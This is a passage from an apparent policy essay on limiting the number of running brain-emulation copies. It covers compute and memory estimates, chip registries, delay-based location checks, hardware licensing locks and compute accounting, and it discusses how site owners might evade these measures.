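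At the first two levels, memory limits the number of minds far more than arithmetic does. The least demanding kind of mind needs the arithmetic of one chip but the memory of 625, so the site can hold 114 such minds, each drawing 875 kilowatts. A spiking mind needs more fast memory than all 71,000 chips combined. That result depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's count of 10¹⁵ connections. With the 10¹⁴ that Feng and colleagues used, seven minds would fit. A host could also keep part of each mind in slower, cheaper memory and run it more slowly.

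Many copies of one mind may need less memory than the same number of different minds. At the spiking level, each connection takes eight bytes, four for where it leads and four for its current state. Copies whose wiring has not yet changed could share the first four, so they might need little more than half as much memory.

An emulation also needs a body and surroundings. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a convincing environment would take several hundred trillion operations per second, which they considered a tiny fraction of the total. That is true if a mind needs 10¹⁸ operations per second, but if it needs only 10¹⁵, an environment of that quality could add a third or more to the computing power required.

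Engineering alone can change these results greatly. Ignoring memory, the site can run 71 minds at 10¹⁸ operations a second each if its chips run at their peak. If they reach only 1% of that peak, as LineShine did, the site runs less than one mind in real time. Nvidia's later B200 chip performs about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 1 kilowatt, or 2 kilowatts on the same assumption about overheads. If the host replaced the H100s with B200s, the site would have 50,000 chips and run about 112 minds at full utilisation. Software that needed a hundredth of the computation would raise that to more than 11,000. The same electricity could therefore support very different numbers of minds even if neuroscientists agreed that 10¹⁸ was right for today's methods.

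The wage argument narrows the range a little. Suppose again that half of the contract lawyer's $60 a day goes on hardware and, generously, that all of that half pays for electricity at 5 cents a kilowatt-hour. Thirty dollars a day buys 600 kilowatt-hours, enough for a steady draw of 25 kilowatts. A copy that draws more than this could not cover its costs on $60 a day. At 1.4 megawatts, her electricity alone would cost about $1,700 a day, more than four times what the human lawyers originally earned, and nobody would copy her for the money. The collapse in wages therefore requires minds that draw 25 kilowatts or less, in which case the 100-megawatt site holds at least 4,000 of them. A cap meant to protect wages is thus needed only once minds are cheap to run, which is also when a farm is easiest to hide.

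### Why a fixed threshold would go out of date

A fixed limit on computing power can become both too strict for ordinary computing and too lax for emulation. Suppose a legislature accepts that one mind needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s and regulates every site above that level. Reaching it today takes about 1,000 H100s, which few people own. If peak performance per chip keeps tripling every two years, it will rise 243-fold in a decade, and five chips will exceed the limit. A law written for data centres would then cover a single office server. If software becomes a hundred times more efficient, a site just below the limit could legally run almost a hundred minds.

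Setting the limit as a number of chips avoids the first problem but makes the second worse. A site with 1,000 chips of the later kind and the leaner software could do enough arithmetic for about 24,000 minds, although memory would probably limit it to far fewer. A limit in megawatts has the same weakness, to the extent that chips do more work per watt.

Legislators who wrote the adjustments into the law in advance would have to rely on forecasts of computing prices, which have a poor record. Sandberg and Bostrom projected that a million dollars would buy 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2019 if prices followed supercomputers, or by 2042 if they followed ordinary computers. Carlsmith's figures for 2020, about $10,000 for a chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second, imply that a million dollars bought around 10¹⁶. A law tied to the faster trend would have been wrong by a factor of a hundred after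 little more than a decade.

Progress in software is even harder to predict. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) cites a run on Japan's K computer in which 82,944 nodes took 2,482 seconds to simulate one second of a network with 11.1 trillion synapses. The paper's own platform later simulated 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 GPUs, running 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Measured as synapses multiplied by speed, this is roughly a hundredfold improvement from chips and software together, though the models differ enough to make the comparison loose. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that algorithmic shortcuts might drastically reduce the computing power needed, and that cheap special-purpose hardware could improve performance by several orders of magnitude if it suited the task.

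Memory might be a steadier unit for a legal threshold than arithmetic speed. Zanichelli and colleagues compare Japan's Earth Simulator of 2004 with the American machine El Capitan, two decades newer. Arithmetic speed grew about 42,400-fold between them, and memory only 540-fold. An emulation also has to store the person's memories, which ought to limit how far it can be shrunk. But the storage they require may be very small. Sandberg and Bostrom's survey of earlier estimates includes one from 1986, based on psychological experiments, that a person retains about 1.5 billion bits over a lifetime, or less than 200 megabytes. If the rest of the person's brain were close enough to a standard model that many emulations could share, a threshold based on memory would fail as well.

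The first working emulation would replace much of this guesswork with a measurement, at least for one design. Until then, a statute would do better to limit the number of minds a site could run at real-time speed and let an agency convert that number into chips and memory as the evidence changes. The agency would have to err on the low side when estimating the computing power a mind needs, because better software would let chips that people already own run more minds.

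## Chip registries and licensed data centres

Once an agency has decided how many chips one mind needs, it has to find out who owns that many. A chip registry could show this if it recorded who held every controlled chip from manufacture to destruction. No government has built one for AI chips. But the United States has restricted exports of these chips since 2022, and AI researchers have drafted plans for tracking them, so there is some evidence about what would work.

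### From the factory to the scrapyard

Tracking every advanced chip is conceivable only because so few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in AI data centres but has them made by others, mainly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced chips as of 2023, according to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. TSMC prints the finest layers with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, sells. The fast memory beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Officials stationed at a few factories could therefore record nearly every new chip before it reached a customer. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give this as one reason to track chips rather than hope to detect secret data centres.

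Each chip needs an identity that nobody can transfer to another chip. Recent accelerators can be identified by a secret key stored inside them, and the registry would hold the matching public key. An inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the secret key, and the inspector checks the signature with the public key. A serial number on the casing would not be enough, because anyone can print one.

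A stored key can reliably identify a chip only while the key stays secret. Anyone who extracts it can make any computer pass as that chip. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying a chip by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their prototype re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests that a registry entry might hold the chip's identifier, the company that bought it and the place where it is installed. IAPS compares this to the registers of stolen mobile phones. Every phone sends a unique number to the network when it connects, and the network blocks any phone reported stolen. This works because a phone isn't much use without a network, whereas an AI chip can run for months without any outside connection.

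The registry then has to record every change in a chip's ownership. The manufacturer can report the first sale. The buyer and seller would both have to report any resale, and the seller should remain responsible for the chip until the buyer confirms delivery, because chips could otherwise disappear between the two. Chips sold before the registry existed are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes looking for them through supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, intelligence work, electricity use and whistleblowers.

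A dishonest owner can probably hide working chips most easily by reporting them as scrapped, since accelerators do fail and go out of date. Suppose the 100-megawatt site described earlier falsely reports 5% of its 71,000 chips dead each year. The owner gains 3,550 unlisted accelerators a year, which together have enough fast memory for five emulations at the least demanding level in the 2008 estimates. The registry should therefore close a chip's entry only after an inspector has seen the chip destroyed or taken it away.

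### What a licensed site would have to allow

Scher and Thiergart describe a low-tech method, usable with existing chips, for checking registry entries. Inspectors visit each data centre, count the chips and install security cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart argue that such physical access can often substitute for monitoring technology that doesn't exist yet. This is politically difficult because a government would have to admit foreign inspectors to some of its most sensitive buildings.

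The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes further. MIRI wants to halt work towards AI that far exceeds human abilities. The treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, at least until tamper-resistant devices on the chips could do some of the monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

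With today's methods, a threshold of 16 chips would cover any emulation running at a useful speed. By the lowest of the 2008 estimates, 16 H100s can do the arithmetic for 16 minds, but they have only 1.3 terabytes of fast memory, and each of those minds needs 50 terabytes.

The licensing threshold looks less reliable for the copies that threaten wages, because those have to be cheap to run. An emulated contract lawyer earning $60 a day could pay for at most about 25 kilowatts, enough for roughly 18 H100s with their overheads. A mind that needed slightly less hardware would fit under the threshold, and anybody with half a million dollars could run one without a licence.

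An owner might also try to stay below the threshold by spreading chips over many addresses. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors of AI hardware may have to monitor even fairly small data centres, because distant sites can increasingly train one model together. Splitting a single emulation between sites is harder, because a signal needs 5 milliseconds to cross 1,000 kilometres of optical fibre, while a conventional brain simulation updates its neurons every 0.1 milliseconds of brain time. If every update had to wait for data from a site that far away, the mind would run about fifty times slower than real time. But separate copies don't need to exchange data, so a hundred of them could run in a hundred small buildings. A threshold for emulations would therefore have to be low enough to cover the hardware for one mind, even if the law is meant to prevent a workforce of thousands.

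No site can be completely secure against its own owner. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) argues for the standard that nuclear inspectors use, that interference should leave traces. Under that standard, a site licence could treat a broken seal or a blank camera as a violation in itself, without requiring inspectors to prove what the owner did.

### How many chips inspectors need to check

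Inspectors could not examine every chip in a large registry, but they could learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose 1% of the entries are false, meaning that the chip isn't where its owner says it is. The chance that 300 randomly chosen entries are all accurate is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so inspectors who check 300 entries have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The number of checks needed is practically the same for a registry of 100,000 chips as for one of ten million.

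In general, if a share *f* of the entries is false, the probability that *n* checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry in a chip registry, inspectors need to check about 3/*f* entries at random, where *f* is the fraction of entries that are false. If one entry in a thousand is false, they need about 3,000 checks.

If all 300 entries checked are accurate, inspectors can be fairly confident that less than 1% of the registry is false. In a registry of a million chips, nearly 10,000 accelerators could still be missing, enough to run about 16 emulations at the least demanding level. Reducing the possible number missing to below 625, the number needed to hold one such emulation in memory, would take about 4,800 checks, which is a lot of visits but not an unreasonable number for an international inspectorate.

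The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every false entry they draw. If owners can pass half of the checks on missing chips, perhaps by borrowing a neighbour's, 300 checks find a false entry only 78% of the time. The calculation also assumes that inspectors draw individual entries from the whole registry. They would travel less if they chose a sample of buildings and checked every chip inside, but cheating is likely to be concentrated in a few places. If all the false entries belong to one of 1,000 sites, inspectors who visit 300 sites have only a 30% chance of reaching it.

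Visits also have to be unannounced. The Chip Security Act, an American bill discussed below, would allow "periodic on-site audits". *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026), a post by a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, points out that periodic audits need not be random, and that an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware out beforehand. Inspectors who sample from the registry also cannot select a chip that somebody kept out of it, so a regime would have to search for undeclared sites as well.

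### Checking a chip's location by signal delay

Someone can move a chip the day after an inspection, so several groups also want to check locations remotely. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains the method using the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A "landmark" server at a known location sends a challenge, the chip signs it and replies, and the server measures the delay. The longer the reply takes, the farther away the chip could be.

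Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Because the signal has to go out and back, a reply after *t* milliseconds means:

distance from the server ≤ 100 × *t* kilometres

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds. The chip is at most 400 kilometres away, so it could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away, but not in China. Each server's reply places the chip within a circle around that server, so with several servers, the chip must lie where all the circles overlap.

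Timing a chip's replies to a server is an attractive way to check its location because a smuggler can delay a reply but can't make the signal travel faster than light. The smuggler can therefore make the chip look farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. GPS is more precise, but IAPS cites researchers who built a device to fake its signals for about $200, and the signals tend not to reach chips deep inside a data centre.

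Radio signals travel faster than signals in fibre, at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. Inspectors could use that speed in the formula, which would make the bound impossible to beat. But many chips in their declared locations, perhaps more than half according to IAPS, would then fail the test because their replies take too long to prove that they are close. Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. In one IAPS example, data sent from Moscow to New York travelled 11,050 kilometres through several European cities, although the two are about 7,500 kilometres apart.

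The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, written in support of the bill, gives a median location error of about 60 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a figure from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. Either is usually accurate enough to identify the country, but not to distinguish a licensed data centre from an unlicensed one across the road, so site licensing would still need inspectors.

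IAPS thinks a software-only location-verification system aimed at chip smuggling could be set up and run for several years for less than $1 million. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmark servers would give good accuracy worldwide.

A bigger problem is a chip that doesn't reply at all. It cannot run a mind while it is switched off, but it might be running with its network cable unplugged, and from a distance the two look the same. A hidden farm could work offline and send out its results on a disk. Inspectors would have to treat prolonged silence as grounds for a visit, and would make many fruitless trips to warehouses and repair shops. The stronger alternative is a chip that cannot run without a current licence.

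Delay checks also depend on the chip's key staying secret. A smuggler who extracts the key can install it on a cheap computer in Singapore, which will reply promptly while the real accelerator runs in another country. Even a genuine reply shows only where the chip is, not who is renting it, let alone whether it is running a mind.

### Twelve months of approvals and a rule that never applied

The American system of export licences is the closest thing to a chip registry in current law. In October 2022 and October 2023, the United States restricted exports to China of chips above certain performance thresholds and of the equipment to make them. Ansari observes that the controls are based on the assumption that officials can verify who ends up using a chip and detect diversion through third countries, but provide no means of doing either.

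In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a broader rule, known as the diffusion rule, which came close to combining site licences with national quotas. Trusted companies could apply for "validated end user" status, which let them import chips for approved data centres. Other buyers outside the closest US allies were limited to a combined total equivalent to 50,000 advanced GPUs per country, according to a summary in The FPS Review. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before the main requirements were due to apply, that it would rescind the rule, so nobody ever had to comply.

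Policy then loosened further before it tightened again. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerators to approved Chinese customers. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that a month later the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for a bill that would write licence thresholds into law. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. A copy cap would have to last for decades, but nothing in this record suggests that chip policy stays fixed for even two years.

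Chinese AI developers had been renting restricted accelerators in overseas data centres, which let them use the chips without importing them. The Commerce Department's latest rule, an interim rule issued on 16 November 2026, is directed against this practice. An emulation's owner could similarly send the mind file to a licensed data centre abroad and run a copy there. The chip registry would not show that the copy existed, even if every entry were accurate.

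### How many chips get through

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody can count smuggled chips directly, and CNAS had to infer the numbers from public evidence.

Individual cases suggest that chip smuggling is well organised. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that sponsors of a bill to reward whistleblowers cite at least eight networks with deals worth more than $100 million each. At the H100 price that Scher and colleagues give, $100 million buys about 3,200 chips. CSIS describes an allegation that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If so, even control of the dominant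 manufacturer does little to restrict access to chips unless officials also know who its customers are.

The table converts some of these quantities into numbers of minds, treating every chip as an H100 and using three assumptions about how many chips a mind needs. The first two are based on memory requirements, with 10¹⁴ connections for the spiking level. The third is the most chips that a copy earning $60 a day could afford to power.

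| Quantity | Chips | Minds at 625 chips (groups of neurons) | Minds at 10,000 chips (spiking neurons) | Minds at 18 chips (the $60-a-day limit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed outside monitored sites in MIRI's draft | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smuggled to China in 2024, CNAS low estimate | 10,000 | 16 | 1 | about 560 |
| Country quota in the diffusion rule | 50,000 | 80 | 5 | about 2,800 |
| Smuggled to China in 2024, CNAS middle estimate | 140,000 | 224 | 14 | about 7,800 |
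| Approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 | 880,000 | about 1,400 | 88 | about 49,000 |

As long as each mind needs hundreds or thousands of chips, 140,000 smuggled chips would add a few hundred copies at most. That would be enough to defeat an outright ban on emulation, or a rule meant to protect a single person from theft, but it would barely affect wages. Once minds are cheap enough to affect wages, the same number of chips could hold about 7,800 copies, more than the 4,400 that filled the hypothetical market for contract lawyers.

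### The Chip Security Act and its critics

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make chip smuggling easier to detect, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location verification for exported AI chips and would require manufacturers to report credible information about diversion. The committee's text gives the department a year to impose the verification requirement and lets it choose among several methods, including on-site audits and delay-based location checks.

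The bill was still not law in early December 2026. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* cites unnamed sources who say that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could of course track its chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

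The claim of infeasibility now looks weak. Engineers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which measures network delays. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that it would require the tool for non-American "neoclouds", companies that rent out accelerators. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, but no outsider has checked that number. The company has not said when the requirement begins or what happens to a customer who refuses. It also plans physical inspections after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

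Another objection is that tracking could lead to remote control. Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign group's defence of the bill, says the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But the clause it quotes only rules out reading the bill as requiring them, so companies could still add them voluntarily. China's cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors, which the company denies, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. An emulation has a more personal reason to worry, because disabling the chip she runs on would also stop her.

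### Whether emulations would need the same chips

Counting chips, sampling a registry and timing replies work the same way whatever program is running. If the first human emulations run on large clusters of data-centre accelerators, a registry built for AI would already list most of the relevant machines. However, it would also have to cover domestic sites to support a cap on copies. The Chip Security Act applies to chips sent abroad, so it would not cover an emulation farm in Texas.

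Timing is a bigger uncertainty. Ansari warns that the concentration of chip manufacturing is a temporary advantage. He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. That is about eight years at most, which is soon enough if emulations are decades away, but manufacturing would have to stay concentrated until then. The concentration would end if China or anyone else built a full supply chain of its own, and export controls give China a strong reason to try. It would also matter much less if older factories, which many countries have, could make chips good enough to run a mind.

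Emulations might not use AI accelerators. They are limited more by memory than by arithmetic, and some of the most promising hardware for brain simulation keeps its memory on the processor. A regulator who defined controlled chips by arithmetic speed could miss that hardware. Registering fast memory as well as processors might therefore suit emulations better, at least while three companies make nearly all fast memory.

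Copies would be hardest to limit if an emulated mind could run on consumer hardware. A registry can track a few million accelerators from a handful of factories to a few thousand buildings, but hundreds of millions of home computers and games consoles would be much harder to track. Brian Mast, the committee chairman behind the bill on licence thresholds, said that if the chips were only for war games on an Xbox, Nvidia's chief executive could sell as many as he liked to anybody. A cap on copies would have to control those sales too if an Xbox could run an emulated mind.

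## Metered computing and chips that need a licence to run

Several researchers have proposed chips that count their own work and stop at a limit unless a regulator has signed permission for more. They suggested these because a registry does not measure how much work a chip does and cannot stop one that has gone missing.

### How a licence works

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a simple version. The owner sends the regulator the chips' identity numbers, by email if necessary. If the regulator approves, it returns a small file for each chip. The file identifies the chip, carries a serial number and specifies how many clock cycles (ticks of the timer that paces its work) the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip holds the matching public key. The scheme is usually called offline licensing because the chip doesn't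 need to be online. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that a licence could also arrive on physical media.

The chip checks that the licence file names this chip, that its serial number is higher than any the chip has already used, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is genuine. It then stores the serial number in memory that the owner cannot easily alter, so that the same file won't work twice, and adds the allowance to its meter. The meter falls with every cycle, and when it reaches zero the chip halts until it has another licence. Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

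The scheme uses licences that expire because a chip's owner controls its cables and could block a "stop" command. The owner gains nothing by blocking a new licence, because the chip stops when the old one expires.

A chip need not stop completely when its licence expires. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) also considers letting the chip continue at reduced capacity, and Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which it drops to 1% of normal performance. This would be a poor way to limit copies, because a site with 100,000 expired chips could still do as much arithmetic as one with 1,000 licensed chips. If the restriction did not reduce usable memory, the site could also hold as many minds as before, each running at a hundredth of its former speed.

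Computer makers already sell capacity in a similar way. For more than two decades, IBM has shipped mainframes with more processors than the customer has bought. When the customer pays, a code activates the spare ones, either permanently or for a few days. IBM also charges for some mainframe software according to the month's highest four-hour average use. Ansari mentions a newer example, Intel On Demand, which charges customers to switch on features already built into a server processor. But these products were not designed to resist an owner willing to spend millions of dollars unlocking thousands of machines. A mainframe customer has a contract and a support engineer, and would lose a lot by cheating.

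### Where to put the lock

Petrie's 2024 design puts the lock in firmware, the low-level code that starts and manages a chip. He estimated that a proof of concept would take about three months and a more robust version six. Judging from public documentation, the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features already, but they offer limited protection against somebody with physical access to the chip. A single faulty firmware release can also do lasting damage, because any chip not yet updated past that version will still accept it. Nvidia made a similar mistake in 2021, when it published a driver that removed its own limit on cryptocurrency mining.

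A year later, *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposed building thousands of locks into the silicon. Each is a small circuit that controls a simple but essential job, such as directing data left or right. Its usage allowance starts at zero whenever the power comes on. To raise it, the circuit generates a random number, the regulator signs a licence for that number, and the circuit checks the signature. An attacker would have to defeat most of the locks without damaging the logic around them. Ten thousand would take up about 0.5% of an H100's area, though Ansari thinks this estimate leaves little room for protection against physical attacks.

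In one calculation, Petrie uses figures of a million chips, 1,000 circuits on each chip, and two licences a day for each circuit. With those figures, regulators' computers would sign two billion licences a day.

The design is meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. That threshold is sensible for AI training but may be too high for emulations, since 10,000 unlocked chips could run about 560 copies of the $60-a-day contract lawyer.

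Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEG, concentrate the protection in one place. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which a small separate computer, called the guarantee processor, sits between the accelerator and the outside world and can inspect everything that passes. A sealed enclosure surrounds both. If its sensors detect an intrusion, the system wipes its secret keys and can also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The guarantee processor can check licences, count work and sign statements about that work. It can also accept new rules if the right parties, such as a majority of some group of states, have signed them.

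Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe the engineering problems of building tamper-resistant enclosures for chips. An accelerator can give off 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to release heat while keeping tools out. A box around a whole rack is easier to design than one around each chip, but an intruder who opens it reaches every chip inside, and for security the operator should not open it to replace a failed chip. Sealed modules that protect cryptographic keys are already on sale, and nobody has publicly broken the four with the highest American security rating. Even so, Petrie and Aarne think a nation-state could probably compromise the best enclosures available.

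Ansari points out that a single guarantee processor is easier to protect than thousands of scattered circuits but is a single point of failure. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the processor would slow the accelerator. Any slowdown could matter more for an emulation than for much other work, because moving data between chips already limits how fast an emulation runs.

### Limits on how many chips may be linked

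Instead of metering use, a regulator could restrict how chips connect. Scher and Thiergart describe pods of, say, 128 chips with fast links inside the pod and very slow links to everything else. This is meant to let people use trained AI models while making it impractical to train a large one across many pods. Inspectors could enforce the limit on existing chips with network equipment, cameras and site visits, without reading anyone's code.

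Limiting the links between pods works well for emulations as long as minds are large. A pod of 128 H100s has about 10 terabytes of fast memory, while the least demanding mind in the 2008 estimates needs 50 terabytes. That mind would have to run across five pods, and the slow links between them would slow it down. Ansari warns that link limits are becoming less useful against AI developers because new training methods need far less communication, though a single emulation would remain hard to split.

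But the limit would hardly affect a mind small enough to fit inside a pod. Seven copies of the $60-a-day lawyer would fit in one, and they would need outside links only for their work. Ansari describes an American proposal to keep traffic between an approved group of chips and the outside below 1 gigabyte a second, which is more than a thousand times what a video call uses.

### What exists in 2026

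In April 2026, Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware into four levels of readiness. The table gives his ratings for the most relevant ones, along with their likely use for a copy cap.

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating | Use for a copy cap |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records and building power meters | Currently deployable | Estimate a site's total work |
| Limits on cluster size using outside equipment | Near-term | Stop large minds from running at speed |
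| Tamper-resistant work counters on the chip | Requires R&D | Measure work chip by chip |
| FlexHEG records of declared work | Requires R&D | Support compute accounting |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by hardware | Requires R&D | Stop unlicensed chips |
| Link limits built into the chip | Speculative | Stop large minds without outside equipment |

The technology for remote disablement requires research, and its political acceptance is speculative because few countries would want a foreign government to be able to switch off their computers.

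The H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, memory accesses, link traffic and power. Adapting them would be the cheapest way to meter work, but they are meant for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat. He would use them for domestic rules where companies cooperate, and sealed guarantee processors for international agreements.

In 2024, Petrie thought firmware licensing could be in use within a year. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware-enforced licensing as research and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype that measures power use, but it is far from a complete system. For now, a regulator could meter a building but could not rely on a chip to stop running when its licence expired.

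### Accounting for a site's chip-hours

Compute accounting needs less from the chip. The operator tries to show that declared, lawful jobs used nearly all of a site's chip-hours, leaving too few for a violation. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, and Scher and Thiergart describe versions of the method, which has four steps:

1. Inspectors establish the total. A site with 100,000 accelerators has 2.4 million chip-hours a day.
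2. The operator registers each job, including its program, its data, and the chips and hours it used.
3. Inspectors choose pieces of those jobs and run them again on a separate cluster that both sides trust. If the results match, the declaration was probably true.
4. Inspectors add up the hours that the confirmed jobs needed and the hours when sensors show that chips were idle, then subtract the sum from the total.

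The remainder is easiest to picture as a number of chips working round the clock:

unexplained chips = total chips × (1 − share of chip-hours explained)

If the operator explains 99% of the site's chip-hours, 24,000 a day remain unexplained, equal to 1,000 chips in constant use. At 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, those chips could do the arithmetic for about 1,000 minds that each need 10¹⁵ operations a second, or for one mind that needs 10¹⁸. The table adds the effect of memory and shows how much the operator would have to explain to rule out even one mind running full time.

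| Hardware one mind needs | Minds on 1,000 unexplained chips | Share the site must explain to rule out one mind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip (10¹⁵ operations a second, ignoring memory) | 1,000 | Over 99.999% |
| 18 chips (the most a $60-a-day copy can power) | 55 | Over 99.982% |
| 625 chips (10¹⁵ operations a second, counting memory) | 1 | Over 99.375% |
| 1,000 chips (10¹⁸ operations a second, ignoring memory) | 1 | Over 99% |
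| 10,000 chips (spiking neurons, counting memory) | 0 | Over 90% |

How much error is tolerable therefore depends on how much computing a mind needs and on the cap's purpose. A single hidden copy defeats a rule against theft, whereas 55 hidden lawyers would lower the daily wage in the invented market by only $5.50. But a hundred such sites, each with 1% of its computing unexplained, could hold 5,500 copies, enough to push the wage down to its floor.

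The operator could also concentrate the unexplained hours in one part of the day. One per cent of a day is about 14 minutes, so the operator could use all 100,000 chips for that long. At the memory estimate of 625 chips per mind, they could run 160 minds at once. The total subjective time would be about the same as for one or two minds running all day, but the site would be far over a cap on running copies for those 14 minutes. To enforce such a cap, inspectors would have to balance the accounts over minutes rather than days.

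Re-running a job can confirm that it took place, but not that it needed all the hours the operator declared for it. Scher and Thiergart give the innocent example of AI training programs, which often calculate the same intermediate result twice to save memory and so do more arithmetic than the job requires. Suppose an operator declares a job that fills 60,000 chips, when a better-written program would need only 57,000. The operator could run the better program and use the other 3,000 chips, three times the remainder in the earlier example, for undeclared work, and the accounts would still balance. To detect this, inspectors would need to know how efficiently each declared job could run on that hardware, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

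Baker and colleagues were also looking for larger violations, in which thousands of chips are used for several months, so they could work to a much less strict standard than explaining 99.982% of a site's work. They expect that people will still be able to circumvent their technical methods until much more research is done.

Checking declared jobs by re-running them creates a further problem if some of the jobs are emulations. Inspectors would have to load the mind onto their own cluster and run part of the person's life again. This would create another running copy and leave the inspectors holding a file that many people would like to steal. They could perhaps re-run only a few neurons for a few milliseconds, but nobody has worked out whether such small samples would catch a false declaration.

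### What a meter cannot show

Even an accurate meter measures the amount of computation, not the number of minds. A reading of 10¹⁸ operations a second could come from one computationally demanding mind, a thousand less demanding ones or a weather forecast. To convert the reading into subjective time, inspectors must know, through attestation or some other means, that the program is an emulation, and they must know how much computation it needs to run in real time. To count copies, they must also know how fast each one runs, because the same hardware can run a few copies quickly or many slowly.

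Chip-hours or occupied memory would be safer units for metering emulations than arithmetic operations, because a meter that counts operations would miss the time a chip spends waiting for data. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, which continue during that wait. If emulations used only about 1% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, as the LineShine simulation did, an operator could declare a full site idle and understate its arithmetic use by only about 1% of capacity.

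FlexHEG could provide a more informative count. Petrie and Aarne sketch a system in which data passing between chips carries a list of how many operations each contributing chip has performed. The list avoids double counting. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A running total would add the returned 3,000 to the first chip's 2,000 and give 5,000. The list would record 2,000 for the first chip and 1,000 for the second, which add up to the correct 3,000.

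They designed this to limit the total computation behind an AI model, but it might also work as a cap on an emulation's subjective time. The list attached to her current state would show how much computation had gone into running her since she started, and dividing that by the computation needed for one subjective second would give the time she had lived. This use is conjecture, and it would fail if the host could reset the count to zero by saving her to a file and loading her again as new outside data. Petrie and Aarne foresaw the same trick in AI training, and suggest that outside data should need an audited explanation or face a long delay. A delay of months would be hard on an emulation who had only moved to another computer.

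### Chips already sold

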